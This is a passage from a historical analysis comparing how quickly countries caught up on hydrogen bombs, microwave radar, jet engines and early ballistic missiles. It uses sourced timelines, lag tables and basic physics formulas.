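The evidence is weakest for the crucial step, in the spring of 1954. Goncharov says that the work then moved too fast for anyone to write reports establishing who had thought of what. Others have suggested that the Soviets got the idea from a leak. *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (The Bend Bulletin, 2009) reported a claim by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American weapons programme, that there had been another spy at Los Alamos. The American physicist John Wheeler also lost a secret document about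 the hydrogen bomb in January 1953, and the FBI never established what had happened to it. *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) revisits that loss. But Wellerstein and Geist found nothing in the declassified Soviet papers to suggest such a source. Even after designing their own two-stage bomb, Soviet scientists were unsure whether the American ones worked in the same way, which would be odd if they had copied the design.

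The American tests did help in a simpler way. Goncharov writes that another very powerful explosion, the Bravo test of 1 March 1954, convinced the Soviets that an effective method existed. They had already ruled out the Tube and were losing faith in large single-stage bombs, so a two-stage design was the only option left, and they had the answer within weeks. The Soviets probably found the idea themselves, but Herbert York, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, thought they would very probably have taken much longer without the American tests, though he did not say how much longer.

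### Twenty months from idea to test

Ulam and Teller wrote up their idea in March 1951, and the United States tested a bomb based on it 20 months later. The Soviets came up with theirs in the spring of 1954 and also took about 20 months to test it. They were three years behind in both the idea and the test, so they lost no further time in engineering or production.

This was possible because the factories to make the fuel already existed. In 1950 the Soviet government ordered production of the fusion fuels that the Layer Cake needed, and the two-stage bomb used one of them. Without those plants, the Soviet lag would have been longer. Goncharov goes further and argues that the Layer Cake more than made up for the late discovery, but the Americans still tested their bomb three years earlier.

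In the Soviet atomic programme the material had come last, or close to last. In the hydrogen bomb programme the design came last.

### Britain, China and France

The three later entrants also had atomic bombs before they had hydrogen bombs, so the time between the two roughly measures how quickly each country moved from one to the other.

| Country | First fission test | First two-stage test | Time between | Lag behind the United States |
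|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months | none |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months | 3 years |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month | 5 years |
| China | October 1964 | December 1966 | 2 years 2 months | 14 years 2 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | 15 years 10 months |

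China's figure also depends on which test counts. Western writers often date its hydrogen bomb to 17 June 1967, when it dropped a full-power weapon from a bomber. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, prefers 28 December 1966, when China exploded a two-stage device of deliberately reduced power on a tower. Even the later date gives two years and eight months, easily the shortest time of the five.

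Bethe called China's speed a puzzle he could not solve. China was fast partly because it began early. In December 1960, nearly four years before its first atomic test, it set up a separate group to study hydrogen bombs, so that the work would not distract the atomic bomb's designers. Counted from then, the Chinese effort took six years, slightly longer than the Soviet one.

China's leaders were also impatient. In November 1964, the minister in charge of the nuclear industry told Premier Zhou Enlai that a hydrogen bomb would take three to five years. Zhou replied that five was too many, and Mao thought even three was too slow. The ministry merged its two groups of theorists and set a deadline of 1968, chosen so that China would go from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than any other nuclear power.

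The designers learned little from foreign sources. They borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from the Beijing library and found one relevant sentence, which mentioned a "brilliant idea" of Teller's without saying what it was. Magazine photographs were slightly more useful. They showed long, thin missiles, which suggested to one physicist that the warheads inside were not simply large layered spheres.

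Zhang says that China succeeded without foreign help, but by his own account the Chinese began with the Soviet Layer Cake. It is unclear how they got the design. Some sources also say that Fuchs, by then living in East Germany, discussed thermonuclear weapons with a senior Chinese physicist in July 1959. One of the early Chinese models resembled the old American Super. Both models turned out to be dead ends, so whatever China obtained from abroad led it towards designs that others had already abandoned.

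In September 1965 the physicist Yu Min and more than 50 colleagues went to Shanghai to use a computer. Their official task was to improve a large single-stage bomb. A programmer entered a wrong figure, and the calculation showed an impossibly large explosion. Tracing the mistake gave the group a hint of what a real hydrogen bomb would need. Yu worked out the two-stage principle within weeks, and by early November the calculations supported it. In December a deputy minister made the two-stage design the main plan and kept the single-stage bomb as a backup. China tested the new design almost 14 months after Yu's breakthrough. In January 1967 the weapon designers heard a guess that France might test a hydrogen bomb that year, so they moved the full-power test up from October to July and carried it out in June.

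They had no need to hurry, because France was still more than a year from its own test. In *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*, Billaud and Journé (2008) attribute the delay to French political and defence authorities, who did not support thermonuclear research until 1966. Billaud worked on the project, and weapon scientists may be inclined to blame politicians, but the dates support him. About six of the eight and a half years had passed before the government backed the work, and the test came less than three years later. China took just under two years from setting a formal target to its first two-stage test.

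Billaud and Journé also report that a "timely tip from a foreign source" hastened the French success. The source was reportedly British. *Brainpower matters french h bomb* (2019), a blog post about their article, asks whether the French needed the help and credits the French physicist Michel Carayol as the father of the bomb. Either way, a tip that sped up the end of the project cannot explain why it started so late. Bethe had another explanation for the delay: France collected fallout less well than the United States did and received no samples from the Americans. This seems weaker, since nothing indicates that China had better samples.

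The comparison suggests that once a country had the plant and the physicists, its pace depended on how early its government asked for a hydrogen bomb and how long its scientists took to find one idea. More money and people could help with the search, mainly by eliminating wrong answers sooner, but nobody could schedule the discovery, so this sort of lag is harder to forecast than one that depends on building a factory. The lead is also more vulnerable to a hint, because a physicist who is missing one idea may need only a sentence. The hint has to be correct, though, and most of what leaked about the hydrogen bomb before 1951 was wrong.

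All five countries in the table succeeded, so they cannot show how long a country might search without finding the answer.

### The Soviet hydrogen bomb on three clocks

| Clock | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test to test | First American two-stage test, November 1952 | First Soviet two-stage test, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Service to service (first air drop as a substitute) | First American drop, May 1956 | First Soviet drop, November 1955 | 6-month Soviet lead |
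| Effort time | Soviet decree, February 1950 | First Soviet two-stage test, November 1955 | 5 years 9 months |

The Soviet effort lasted nearly twice as long as the gap between the American and Soviet tests because it began 32 months before the Americans succeeded. If the Soviets had waited for proof that a hydrogen bomb was possible and then taken just as long, they would have tested theirs in 1958.

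## Radar and the cavity magnetron

Britain and Germany had each developed working radar independently by the time they went to war in 1939. In early 1943 Germany recovered a microwave radar from a crashed British bomber and discovered that it was about three years behind in this newer technology, which let a bomber crew make out a town through cloud. Britain had already given the technology to the United States.

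### Several inventors of radar

A radar set sends out short pulses of radio waves and picks up the echoes. The waves travel at the speed of light, so the delay gives the distance to whatever reflected them:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

The division by two is needed because the pulse travels to the aircraft and back. An echo from an aircraft 150 kilometres away arrives a thousandth of a second after the pulse is sent. The direction of the echo gives the aircraft's bearing.

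The physics was half a century old. Heinrich Hertz showed in 1886–87 that radio waves reflect off objects, and in 1904 Christian Hülsmeyer, another German, detected a barge on the Rhine with them. He offered his device as a way of preventing collisions between ships, but found little interest. By the 1930s radio engineers had much better equipment, and governments had bombers to worry about. Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen (2013), in *The Cavity Magnetron*, describe work in at least five countries:

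- In 1933 Rudolf Kühnhold began trials of a naval radar in Germany.
- In April 1934 Henri Gutton proposed an obstacle detector for ships in France, and the liner *Normandie* tried it at sea from mid-1935.
- In August 1934 William Hershberger, a US Army engineer, tested a set on ships entering New York Bay.
- In February 1935 Robert Watson-Watt wrote the memorandum that started the British programme.
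- In 1936 the Dutch navy ordered detection trials.

Gutton had never heard of Hülsmeyer. Watson-Watt came to radar through a proposed "death ray". Brow writes that researchers trying to show the ray would not work found that aircraft disturbed radio waves. Japan also had research under way by the early 1930s, according to *Technological Innovation During Protracted War*, a study released by the Pentagon.

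By 1938 Germany had Freya, an early-warning radar that could detect aircraft 40 to 75 kilometres away, depending on their height. Freya used a wavelength of about 2.4 metres, while Chain Home, the British network, used one of about 12 metres, which required enormous fixed masts and gave less accurate positions. Bauer (2004), in *Naxos, the History of a German Mobile Radar Direction Finder 1943-1945*, suggests that Britain may have chosen such long waves because it lacked valves (vacuum tubes) that gave high power at shorter ones. *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* (1997) calls Chain Home a dead-end technology. Chain Home did have a clear technical advantage in range, since it could detect high-flying aircraft at more than twice Freya's best distance, although Brow credits the German sets with longer range.

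### Why Britain gained more from radar in 1940

Hugh Dowding, the head of RAF Fighter Command, built a control system that combined reports from the radar stations and sent fighters to meet each raid, so he did not have to keep aircraft on patrol all day. German stations also passed warnings to fighters, but each unit relied on its own radar and nobody directed the whole defence. The Germans fed radar reports into their existing corps of ground observers. Engineering News (2016) calls this a mistake because a radar position goes out of date much faster than a visual sighting. Physics World's *How Britain was saved by radar* makes a similar comparison with Pearl Harbor, where the Americans had adequate radar in 1941 but no effective plan for using it.

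Brow argues that Britain did better with radar than Germany because it had one specific problem to solve, the bombing of its cities, and because its scientists worked closely with the officers who would use the equipment. German planners expected short offensive wars and gave defensive radar little priority. Industrial strength and money do not explain the difference. On the index of national capability that Brow uses, Germany scored 0.171 in 1940 and Britain 0.094, and all the radar equipment Britain had installed by the end of that year cost about as much as one battleship.

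Secrecy helped Britain too. In the summer of 1939 the Germans flew an airship along the British coast to listen for radar. Brow writes that the airship's receivers covered only the short wavelengths that German sets used. He also reports that the Germans detected the British 12-metre signals, but General Wolfgang Martini, who ran Luftwaffe signals, could not believe anyone would use such long waves for radar. In July 1940 the Luftwaffe's intelligence chief left radar out of his survey of British air defences. The British were no better informed about German radar. A German scientist sent them an account of it in 1939, and the service ministries dismissed it as disinformation.

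Brow concludes that Britain's nine-month advantage in 1940 was "more strategic than technological". The evidence supports him, since Germany had the equipment but was not trying to build a comparable defence at the time. Once Allied bombers began attacking in force, Germany turned its radars into an effective warning system.

### What the magnetron made possible

A radar can separate two targets only if its beam is narrow enough to hit one at a time. The width of the beam depends on the wavelength and the size of the antenna:

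beam width in radians ≈ wavelength ÷ antenna diameter

A dish one metre across, operating at a wavelength of 10 centimetres, gives a beam about six degrees wide. A radar working at 1.5 metres would need an antenna 15 metres across to produce an equally narrow beam, and no aircraft could carry one. The early airborne sets therefore sent radio waves in all directions, including downwards, and reflections from the ground swamped any target farther away than the aircraft's height. A night fighter at 3,000 metres could not detect a bomber more than three kilometres ahead.

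The British knew they needed about a kilowatt of power at a wavelength of 10 centimetres, and ordinary valves could not supply it. A *magnetron* is a valve in which a magnet makes electrons circle a hot central cathode instead of flying straight to the surrounding metal anode. In a *cavity magnetron*, the anode is a copper block with several hollows cut into it. The circling electrons set up electrical oscillations in the hollows, much as air blown across a bottle makes a note. The size of the hollows determines the wavelength.

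John Randall and Henry Boot, physicists at Birmingham University, first ran their cavity magnetron on 21 February 1940. They had sealed it with wax and had to keep it connected to a vacuum pump, but it produced 400 watts at a wavelength of 9.8 centimetres, about a hundred times what British engineers had achieved at that wavelength.

Eric Megaw's team at the General Electric Company in Wembley turned this laboratory apparatus into a sealed valve that a factory could make. The first versions wore out quickly at high power. In May 1940, a few weeks before France fell, the physicist Maurice Ponte brought Megaw two French magnetrons with a better cathode, which Gutton had developed. Ponte's hosts did not tell him about the cavity design. Megaw fitted a French-type cathode to the British valve, which produced 15 kilowatts that summer. Blanchard and colleagues doubt that the magnetron would have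 been ready in time without such contributions from abroad. Megaw and the French had been sharing their work for years, visiting each other's laboratories throughout the 1930s.

### The Tizard Mission

By mid-1940 Britain expected Germany and its conquered territories to outproduce it. Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the government, proposed giving Britain's technical secrets to the United States so that American factories could use them. Churchill approved on 9 August, and in early September the Tizard Mission brought over one of Megaw's magnetrons, which could produce 10 kilowatts.

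The Americans had the cavity magnetron less than seven months after Randall and Boot first tested it. That autumn the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up its Radiation Laboratory to design radars around it. American industry produced more than 150 new types of radar between 1941 and 1944. The Americans had been given a working magnetron and the help of Edward Bowen, a radar physicist who came with it, and their government was willing to pay for the work. Blanchard and colleagues estimate that the Allies soon led Germany by two or three years.

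### The crash near Rotterdam

German engineers had patented cavity magnetrons in 1935 and 1938. But as the war became more costly, Hitler ordered an end to projects that could not reach the front within six months. Wilhelm Runge, who led radar development at the electronics firm Telefunken, saw no use for centimetre waves anyway. He thought an aircraft would reflect such a narrow beam away like a mirror and return too little of it to the receiver. Telefunken's centimetre-wave laboratories closed at the end of November 1942, and on 15 January 1943 the Air Ministry refused to reopen them.

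On 3 February 1943 a British Stirling bomber crashed south-east of Rotterdam. It was carrying H2S, a radar that used a cavity magnetron to map the ground below. The Germans assembled a committee of industrial, academic and military experts, which first met on 22 February. It ordered a receiver to detect the British radar and, at the same time, a copy of the radar itself.

### A detector within months

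The detector, called Naxos, was much easier to build. A radar has to pick up an echo, which weakens with the fourth power of the distance because the signal spreads out on both legs of the trip. A detector receives the pulse directly, so the signal weakens only with the square of the distance. At ten times the range, the echo is 10,000 times weaker, but the direct signal is only 100 times weaker. An enemy can therefore detect a radar from much farther away than the radar can detect the enemy.

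Naxos could therefore be crude. Two plastic rods, spinning about 1,300 times a minute, picked up the pulses and fed them straight to a crystal and an amplifier. A small screen showed the transmitter's bearing but not its distance. To save time, the engineers built early versions from parts of obsolete identification sets.

The German navy had five Naxos sets by May 1943, probably for trials. The airborne version first flew experimentally on 11 September, and by late November the Germans were plotting H2S transmissions. Bauer's figures add up to about 280 sets fitted or operational across three Luftwaffe versions by 30 July 1944. Night fighters with Naxos could find bombers by their H2S transmissions. In July 1944, a senior British signals officer recommended that crews keep H2S switched off until they were within 40 miles of enemy territory. Naxos had reduced the value of H2S before Germany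 had a comparable radar in general use.

### A copy that came too late

The first steps of the copying went just as fast. Bauer (2009), in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology*, works from the committee's minutes. He infers from those of 17 March 1943 that Telefunken had already made and tested a copy of the British valve. By 19 May it had certainly delivered four. Committee members saw the first of six complete H2S copies on 1 June, and it was flying later that month. Its range was only 6 kilometres at first, when they had expected at least 20, but by October the best of the copies could reach 60 to 70.

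Germany then had to make the sets in quantity. The programme was short of good magnets, test equipment and engineers. By July the Sanitas Works, a maker of X-ray equipment, was producing ten magnetrons a week. Around the beginning of September, bombing destroyed the branch that made them, and Telefunken could then supply only five a month.

By February 1944 the Germans were testing Berlin A, a redesign with half the bulk of H2S. By 1 July the manufacturers had delivered about 35. Bauer believes that they built about 500 in all, of which perhaps 100 were operating when the war ended. The navy used the set with some success, but the Luftwaffe had few bombers left to put it in. Night fighters carrying a version of the set shot down several aircraft in the last days of the war.

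Bauer blames the German delay on wartime shortages and bombing, and rejects the idea that German engineers did not understand the technology. They copied the valve quickly after the crash, which supports his view of that period. It does not excuse the earlier decision to close the laboratories, which Germany made when it had the engineers and faced less bombing.

Once Britain chose to fly the magnetron over occupied Europe, Germany was almost bound to get one from a crash. By 17 March the committee could already examine the remains of a second H2S set, and more followed.

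### Cavity magnetrons that nobody used

In 1936 and 1937, N. F. Alekseev and D. D. Malairov built a four-cavity magnetron in Leningrad that produced 300 watts at 9 centimetres. Their paper appeared in a Soviet physics journal in April 1940. In Japan, Yoji Ito, a naval officer, and his brother Shigeru Nakajima had an eight-cavity device that produced 500 watts at 10 centimetres by April 1939, ten months before Randall and Boot tested theirs. When Nakajima saw the British magnetron in a London museum in 1953, he could not at first tell it from his own.

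These devices were about as powerful as the Birmingham prototype, so the invention alone cannot explain the Allied lead. The Soviet pair could not raise the power without burning out the cathode. Megaw had faced a similar problem, but his French colleagues had solved it, and he had an Admiralty contract to finish the work. The Japanese kept their work secret, so other countries did not benefit from it, and Japan itself gained little because its armed forces showed little interest in radar before war broke out in Europe.

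Germany is the clearest example of a country that had the information and did not act on it. According to a German report of May 1943, which the British radar pioneer Bernard Lovell came across in 2001, Telefunken already knew the cavity principle from a Soviet publication. The report dates that publication to 1936, four years before the journal paper, so it is unclear exactly how the principle reached the company. Knowing it had not led Telefunken to build a microwave radar. Germany's own patents had not persuaded the authorities to start such work either, but they started it within three weeks of obtaining the wreck of a working radar. A publication can save a rival the work of inventing something, but someone must still see a use for it and pay for development. Soviet theory on how waves scatter from edges later went unused in the Soviet Union in much the same way, until American stealth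 designers took it up.

### The radar lags on three clocks

Since neither country was following the other in early-warning radar, the table covers only Germany's lag behind Britain in microwave radar.

| Clock | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test to test (valve) | Randall and Boot's magnetron, February 1940 | German copies, March to May 1943 | 3 years 1 month to 3 years 3 months |
| Service to service | British airborne microwave radar, 1941 | Berlin A, second half of 1944 | about 3 years |
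| Effort time (valve) | First committee meeting, February 1943 | German copies, March to May 1943 | 1 to 3 months |
| Countermeasure | Capture of H2S, February 1943 | First flight of airborne Naxos, September 1943 | 7 months |

Almost all of the time between the British and German tests had passed before the Stirling crashed. Germany then took more than a year to go from a copied magnetron to a radar in service.

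## Jet engines

The Soviet Union and China both had complete foreign jet engines to take apart. Soviet engineers ran their first copy of a British engine at the end of 1947, about a year after a delegation went to England to buy some. China bought the rights and machinery for another British engine in 1976 and took until 2013 to produce its own version.

### Why the turbine is hard to build

A *turbojet* draws in air, compresses it, burns fuel in it and drives the hot gas out of the back. On its way out the gas spins a turbine, a wheel edged with small blades, which turns the compressor at the front. If the small weight of the fuel is ignored:

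thrust = mass of air per second × (exhaust speed − aircraft speed)

Hotter gas gives more power from an engine of the same size, so designers run the turbine as hot as the metal will bear. The spinning also puts each blade under an enormous load:

outward pull ÷ blade's weight = (rotation speed in radians per second)² × distance from shaft ÷ gravitational acceleration

At 12,000 revolutions a minute, a blade 25 centimetres from the shaft pulls outward with about 40,000 times its own weight. Hot metal under such a load slowly stretches, a process engineers call *creep*. Eventually the blade breaks or rubs against the casing.

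### Whittle, von Ohain and the American copy

As with radar, Britain and Germany each invented the jet engine. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, patented a design in 1930 and first ran an engine on 12 April 1937. Hans von Ohain, a physicist working for the German aircraft maker Heinkel, ran a demonstration engine on hydrogen the same year. Heinkel gave von Ohain steadier backing than the British government gave Whittle, and von Ohain's engine flew first, on 27 August 1939. Whittle's flew on 15 May 1941. Germany's lead of nearly 21 months had almost disappeared by the time jets entered combat. The first British jet squadron went into action in July 1944, according to Ingenium's *Hold on to your shovel, it's time to clear the snow!*, and German jets began attacking Allied aircraft the same month.

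The United States had no comparable engine in 1941, so Britain gave it one, as it had with the magnetron. That October, Britain sent a Whittle engine, drawings of a later model and a few of Whittle's engineers. General Electric, which already built turbochargers with turbines that ran in hot exhaust, had its own version running by April 1942. Two of these engines powered the Bell XP-59A on its first flight in October 1942, a year after the shipment, but the Bell was no faster than the best propeller fighters and never saw combat.

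### Soviet jets with German engines

Arkhip Lyulka, an engineer in Kharkov, began designing a Soviet turbojet in the late 1930s and had partly built an engine when the German invasion stopped the work. In 1945 the Soviet Union captured two German engines already in production, the Junkers Jumo 004 and the BMW 003, along with the factories and many of the staff. The first two Soviet jet fighters flew on 24 April 1946, the Yak-15 with a Jumo engine and the MiG-9 with two BMWs.

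That October the Soviets moved German engine specialists east to keep working on these designs. There were about 600 of them, according to a post in the aviation forum thread *What if the Soviet Union did not recieve RR Derwent & Nene*. But the German engines could not be improved much. Wartime Germany was short of nickel and chromium, so its designers used poorer metals in the hot parts, and a Jumo often lasted no more than 25 hours. The engines also lacked the thrust for the next generation of fighters, as The National Interest's *How a British Turbojet Allowed Russia's MiG-15 to Fight the Air Force* explains.

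Lyulka's own turbojet, the TR-1, passed its tests around the beginning of 1947. It produced about 1,300 kilograms of thrust, compared with about 2,270 for the Nene, which the British firm Rolls-Royce had first run in October 1944.

### The sale of the Nene

In the spring of 1946 Moscow ordered 20 Rolls-Royce engines, a mix of Nenes and smaller Derwents. According to Air & Space Magazine's *The Comet Affair*, Moscow threatened that refusal would harm relations and end any hope of buying Soviet timber, which Britain needed. The government went ahead with the sale even though Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, warned that the Soviets might be producing copies in three to five years.

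The engine designer Vladimir Klimov went to England in December 1946 with a delegation that toured seven companies. Their report reached the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, on 10 January 1947. According to *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45*, the report stressed the reliability and long life of the British engines, and the success of Nimonic 80, a nickel-chromium alloy that resists creep. In 1949 the Minister of Supply told Parliament that Britain had sold 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents.

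Soviet engineers quickly made metric drawings of the engines and analysed the materials, but they took longer to reproduce the alloy, Nimonic 80. Chemical analysis identifies a metal's ingredients, but the metal's strength also depends on how the factory melts, casts and heats it. The first Soviet substitute withstood the temperature but stretched under load, and the factory had to reject many of the blades. The copied Derwent, called the RD-500, first ran on 31 December 1947. Its combustion chambers then cracked, and it did not pass a 100-hour acceptance test until September 1948.

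The MiG-15's prototype used an imported Nene, so it did not have to wait for any of this, and it first flew on 30 December 1947. Soviet factories then built a copy of the Nene called the RD-45, and Klimov enlarged it into the VK-1, which had about a fifth more thrust. British information was imperfect. FlightGlobal reported that a junior minister later told Parliament the Soviets had a prototype in July 1948, seven months after its first flight, and that the fighter had reached squadrons by October 1949.

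The same minister said that Britain had been about five years ahead in 1946, close to the four years and eleven months between the first British and Soviet jet flights. The Ministry of Supply estimated that the sale had cut the lead by about two years. It isn't clear how the ministry reached this figure, but Lyulka's progress makes it plausible. By about 1950 his bureau was testing an engine with roughly twice the Nene's thrust, so without the sale the Soviets would probably have had a suitable engine of their own a few years later. The forum thread also casts doubt on whether the British engines influenced the design of later Soviet ones.

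### China's turbofans

Modern fighters and airliners use *turbofans*, in which a fan at the front sends some of the air around the hot core instead of through it. In 1976 the British company Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to build one, the Spey, and people expected Chinese production to start in about ten years. *Powering Proliferation*, by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, reports that the production line did not produce homegrown engines, called the WS-9, until 2013.

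Most accounts say China began work on a more powerful engine, the WS-10, in 1986 or 1987. Western embargoes after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989 pushed China towards Russia, which licensed it to build the Su-27 fighter, supplied assembly lines and sent engineers to advise in Chinese factories. Holderness and colleagues write that China reverse-engineered Su-27 technology and based the WS-10 on it. The Su-27's engine, the AL-31F, came from Lyulka's old bureau and entered service around 1985. The WS-10 reached squadrons around 2010, about 25 years after the AL-31F, and China was still importing 45 AL-31Fs a year in 2011.

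The WS-10 has since replaced Russian engines in much of the fleet. China showed J-20 stealth fighters with Chinese engines at the 2021 Zhuhai air show (Yeo, 2021, *China preps rollout of a new carrier-based fighter jet*). Shortly before the December 2026 show, photographs showed a J-15T carrier fighter with two WS-10s in place of its AL-31Fs. UA.News' *China reportedly fits J-15T fighters with domestic WS-10 engines* adds that newer versions of the J-10, J-16, J-20 and J-35 had already switched to Chinese engines.

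China began developing the WS-15, an engine meant to give the J-20 its full performance, in the late 1990s. The engine first flew on a J-20 in 2022, according to a Chinese engine expert. VietNamNet's *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ* reports that it was in series production by 2026, based partly on the shape of the exhaust nozzles on new aircraft, but the Chinese government has not confirmed this. VietNamNet puts the WS-15's thrust at 180 to 185 kilonewtons, compared with 156 for the F119 in the American F-22, but thrust does not show how long an engine lasts. Steve Russell, an executive at GE Aerospace, told FlightGlobal that Chinese turbofans were "catching up" but remained less capable. His firm competes for money to stay ahead of China, so he had little reason to understate China's progress.

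China is further behind in civil engines. CSIS's *Tech Edge* (January 2026), a think-tank report led by Navin Girishankar, found that China had no certified commercial jet engine in flight. That is true of airliner engines, but Global Times' *China's homegrown AES100 engine completes first flight test using domestically produced SAF* (2026) reports that China has certified a smaller civil engine, the AES100, which turns the rotors of a tiltrotor aircraft.

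The Chinese C919 airliner still uses the LEAP-1C engine, made by an American-French joint venture. The United States briefly stopped exports of that engine in 2025. A Chinese replacement, the CJ-1000A, had passed most of its certification tests by late November 2026, and an official source expected a certificate in 2027 or 2028. Most of the testing had taken place on the ground, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc sắp đưa động cơ phản lực nội địa lên C919*. Photographs seemed to show the engine flying on a military transport, but its maker had not confirmed this. *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026) explains that changing a certified airliner's engines counts as a major redesign, so the C919 will need checks of its structure, wing and flight controls. Analysts cited in *Why China is racing to develop its own commercial jet engine* (Kok, 2026) did not expect mass production until about 2030.

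### Why owning a foreign engine was not enough

The gas entering a modern fighter's turbine is hotter than the melting point of the blades. They don't melt because air flows through narrow passages inside them and out over the surface. A thin ceramic coating on the surface holds back more of the heat. If the coating flakes or a passage gets blocked, the metal soon fails.

Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and in a hot blade, creep and cracks tend to develop where the crystals meet. Manufacturers therefore cast each blade as a *single crystal*. They cool the mould slowly from the bottom, and a narrow spiral channel lets only one crystal grow up into the blade. A small disturbance or impurity can start a second crystal and ruin the part.

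Aakash estimates in *Why Jet Engines Aren't "Made In China"* that established makers still get usable blades from only 50 to 70 percent of castings, and that a newcomer would get a far smaller share for years. These are one blogger's figures. To get 100 good blades, a factory has to cast about 167 at a yield of 60 percent and about 667 at 15 percent.

A rival can cut open a turbine blade and see its crystal structure, cooling passages and coating. To make one, it must also know how fast to cool the mould and which faults to reject, and much of this knowledge is tacit. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who argue more generally that complexity has made weapons harder to copy, wrote in *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (The Washington Post, 2019) that an error of a tenth of a millimetre can stall an engine. They added in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat) that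 even a 0.1 percent chance of failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

Chinese agents also tried to steal the manufacturing knowledge. American courts convicted Xiaoqing Zheng of conspiring to steal turbine-sealing secrets and Xu Yanjun, an intelligence officer, of targeting experts at Western aerospace firms. Holderness and colleagues judge that China had not managed to build up its own industry with what it stole, partly because its engineers lacked long practical experience. Chinese factories also depended on imported machine tools for the most complex parts. In the early 2020s, Chinese engines were estimated to last at best a quarter as long as Western ones. The spread of the WS-10 since then suggests that reliability has improved.

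### The jet engine lags on three clocks

| Follower and milestone | Test to test | Service to service | Effort time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States behind Britain, first jet aircraft | 1 year 5 months (May 1941 to October 1942) | roughly 1 year (July 1944 to 1945) | 1 year from the British shipment |
| Soviet Union behind Britain, first jet aircraft | 4 years 11 months (May 1941 to April 1946) | about 3 years (July 1944 to 1947) | about 1 year from the capture of German engines |
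| Soviet Union behind Britain, Derwent V engine | 2 years 7 months (June 1945 to December 1947) | about 2 years (1947 to 1949) | about 1 year from the delegation's visit |
| China behind the United States, engine for a stealth fighter | about 25 years (1997 to 2022) | about 20 years (2005 to 2026, unconfirmed) | about 25 years (late 1990s to 2022) |

The Chinese test-to-test figure starts from the first flight of the production-model F-22. Starting from 1990, when prototypes flew with early F119s, would make it 32 years.

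National differences cannot explain most of the change between the 1940s and later decades, because China copied the Nene too. In 1956 a factory in Shenyang began building the VK-1 with Soviet drawings and advisers. The Nene had a simple compressor and solid turbine blades without cooling passages, so the alloy was the only very difficult problem for a copier. Someone copying a modern turbofan must also work out how to cast, cool and coat the blades, and a mistake in any of these can destroy the engine.

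The long Chinese lags probably overstate how hard the engines were to make, though. China had little use for its own Speys until it had an aircraft to put them in, and the JH-7 strike aircraft first flew only in December 1988. Later, China could buy Russian engines, which made the WS-10 less urgent, whereas Stalin had no other supplier once Britain stopped selling.

Standards of durability had also risen. The Soviet Derwent had to run for 100 hours, or just over four days. Airlines expect thousands of hours between overhauls. Girishankar estimates that certifying a new family of airliner engines costs $10 billion and takes 10 to 15 years. Engineers can speed up some tests, but not all, by running an engine harder than normal. If a fault appears after 5,000 hours, finding it takes seven months of non-stop running, and checking that the repair has worked takes another seven.

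## Captured German rocket teams, ICBMs and the first satellites

The Soviet Union and the United States both started from a German rocket, the V-2. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, fifteen months before an American missile covered a comparable distance. In October it launched the first satellite, and the United States followed within four months. But the United States had an ICBM ready for war about two months before the Soviet Union did.

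### The speed a long-range rocket needs

A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and coasts the rest of the way, so its range depends on how fast it is going when the engine stops. On the most economical path, ignoring air resistance:

speed = 7.9 km/s × √(2s ÷ (1 + s))

Here s is the sine of half the angle between the launch point and the target, measured at the centre of the Earth, and 7.9 kilometres per second is the speed of a satellite in a very low orbit. A rocket needs a speed of 1.6 kilometres per second to travel 270 kilometres, about the maximum range of a V-2, and 6.8 kilometres per second to travel 8,000 kilometres.

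The speed a rocket can reach depends on how much of it is fuel:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel ÷ mass without fuel)

The Soviet copy of the V-2 weighed about 13.5 tons, of which 9.2 tons, or 68 percent, was propellant, according to *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000), a history of the Soviet space programme. With the V-2's exhaust speed of about 2 kilometres per second, a one-piece rocket would have to be 97 percent propellant to reach 6.8 kilometres per second, even ignoring gravity. ICBMs therefore use better fuels and drop engines or tanks on the way up.

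For a given design and speed, a warhead twice as heavy needs a rocket about twice as big. A missile that can throw a heavy warhead 8,000 kilometres nearly reaches orbital speed, so it can put a light enough satellite into orbit.

### Dividing up the V-2

Wernher von Braun's team at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, first flew the V-2 successfully in October 1942, and Germany began firing it at London in September 1944. Harrison (2000) notes in *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)* that the missile was 15 or 20 times more powerful than any liquid-fuelled rocket the Soviet Union had built.

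Von Braun and most of his senior colleagues chose to surrender to the Americans. Before the US Army handed the area around the underground factory at Nordhausen to the Red Army, it also removed about 100 V-2s from the factory and 14 tons of documents that the engineers had hidden in a tunnel. The Soviets found ten complete missiles and many parts. They recovered some of the missing drawings from a shipment of German government papers stranded in Prague.

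To make up for the missing people, Soviet engineers opened an institute near Nordhausen and recruited Germans from both sides of the zonal border. They offered good pay, food rations and the chance to stay in Germany, which the Americans would not promise. Their most important recruit was Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on the V-2's flight control. By October 1946 the organisation employed at least 5,000 Germans, and the Soviet engineers working alongside them had compiled a 13-volume study of the captured technology.

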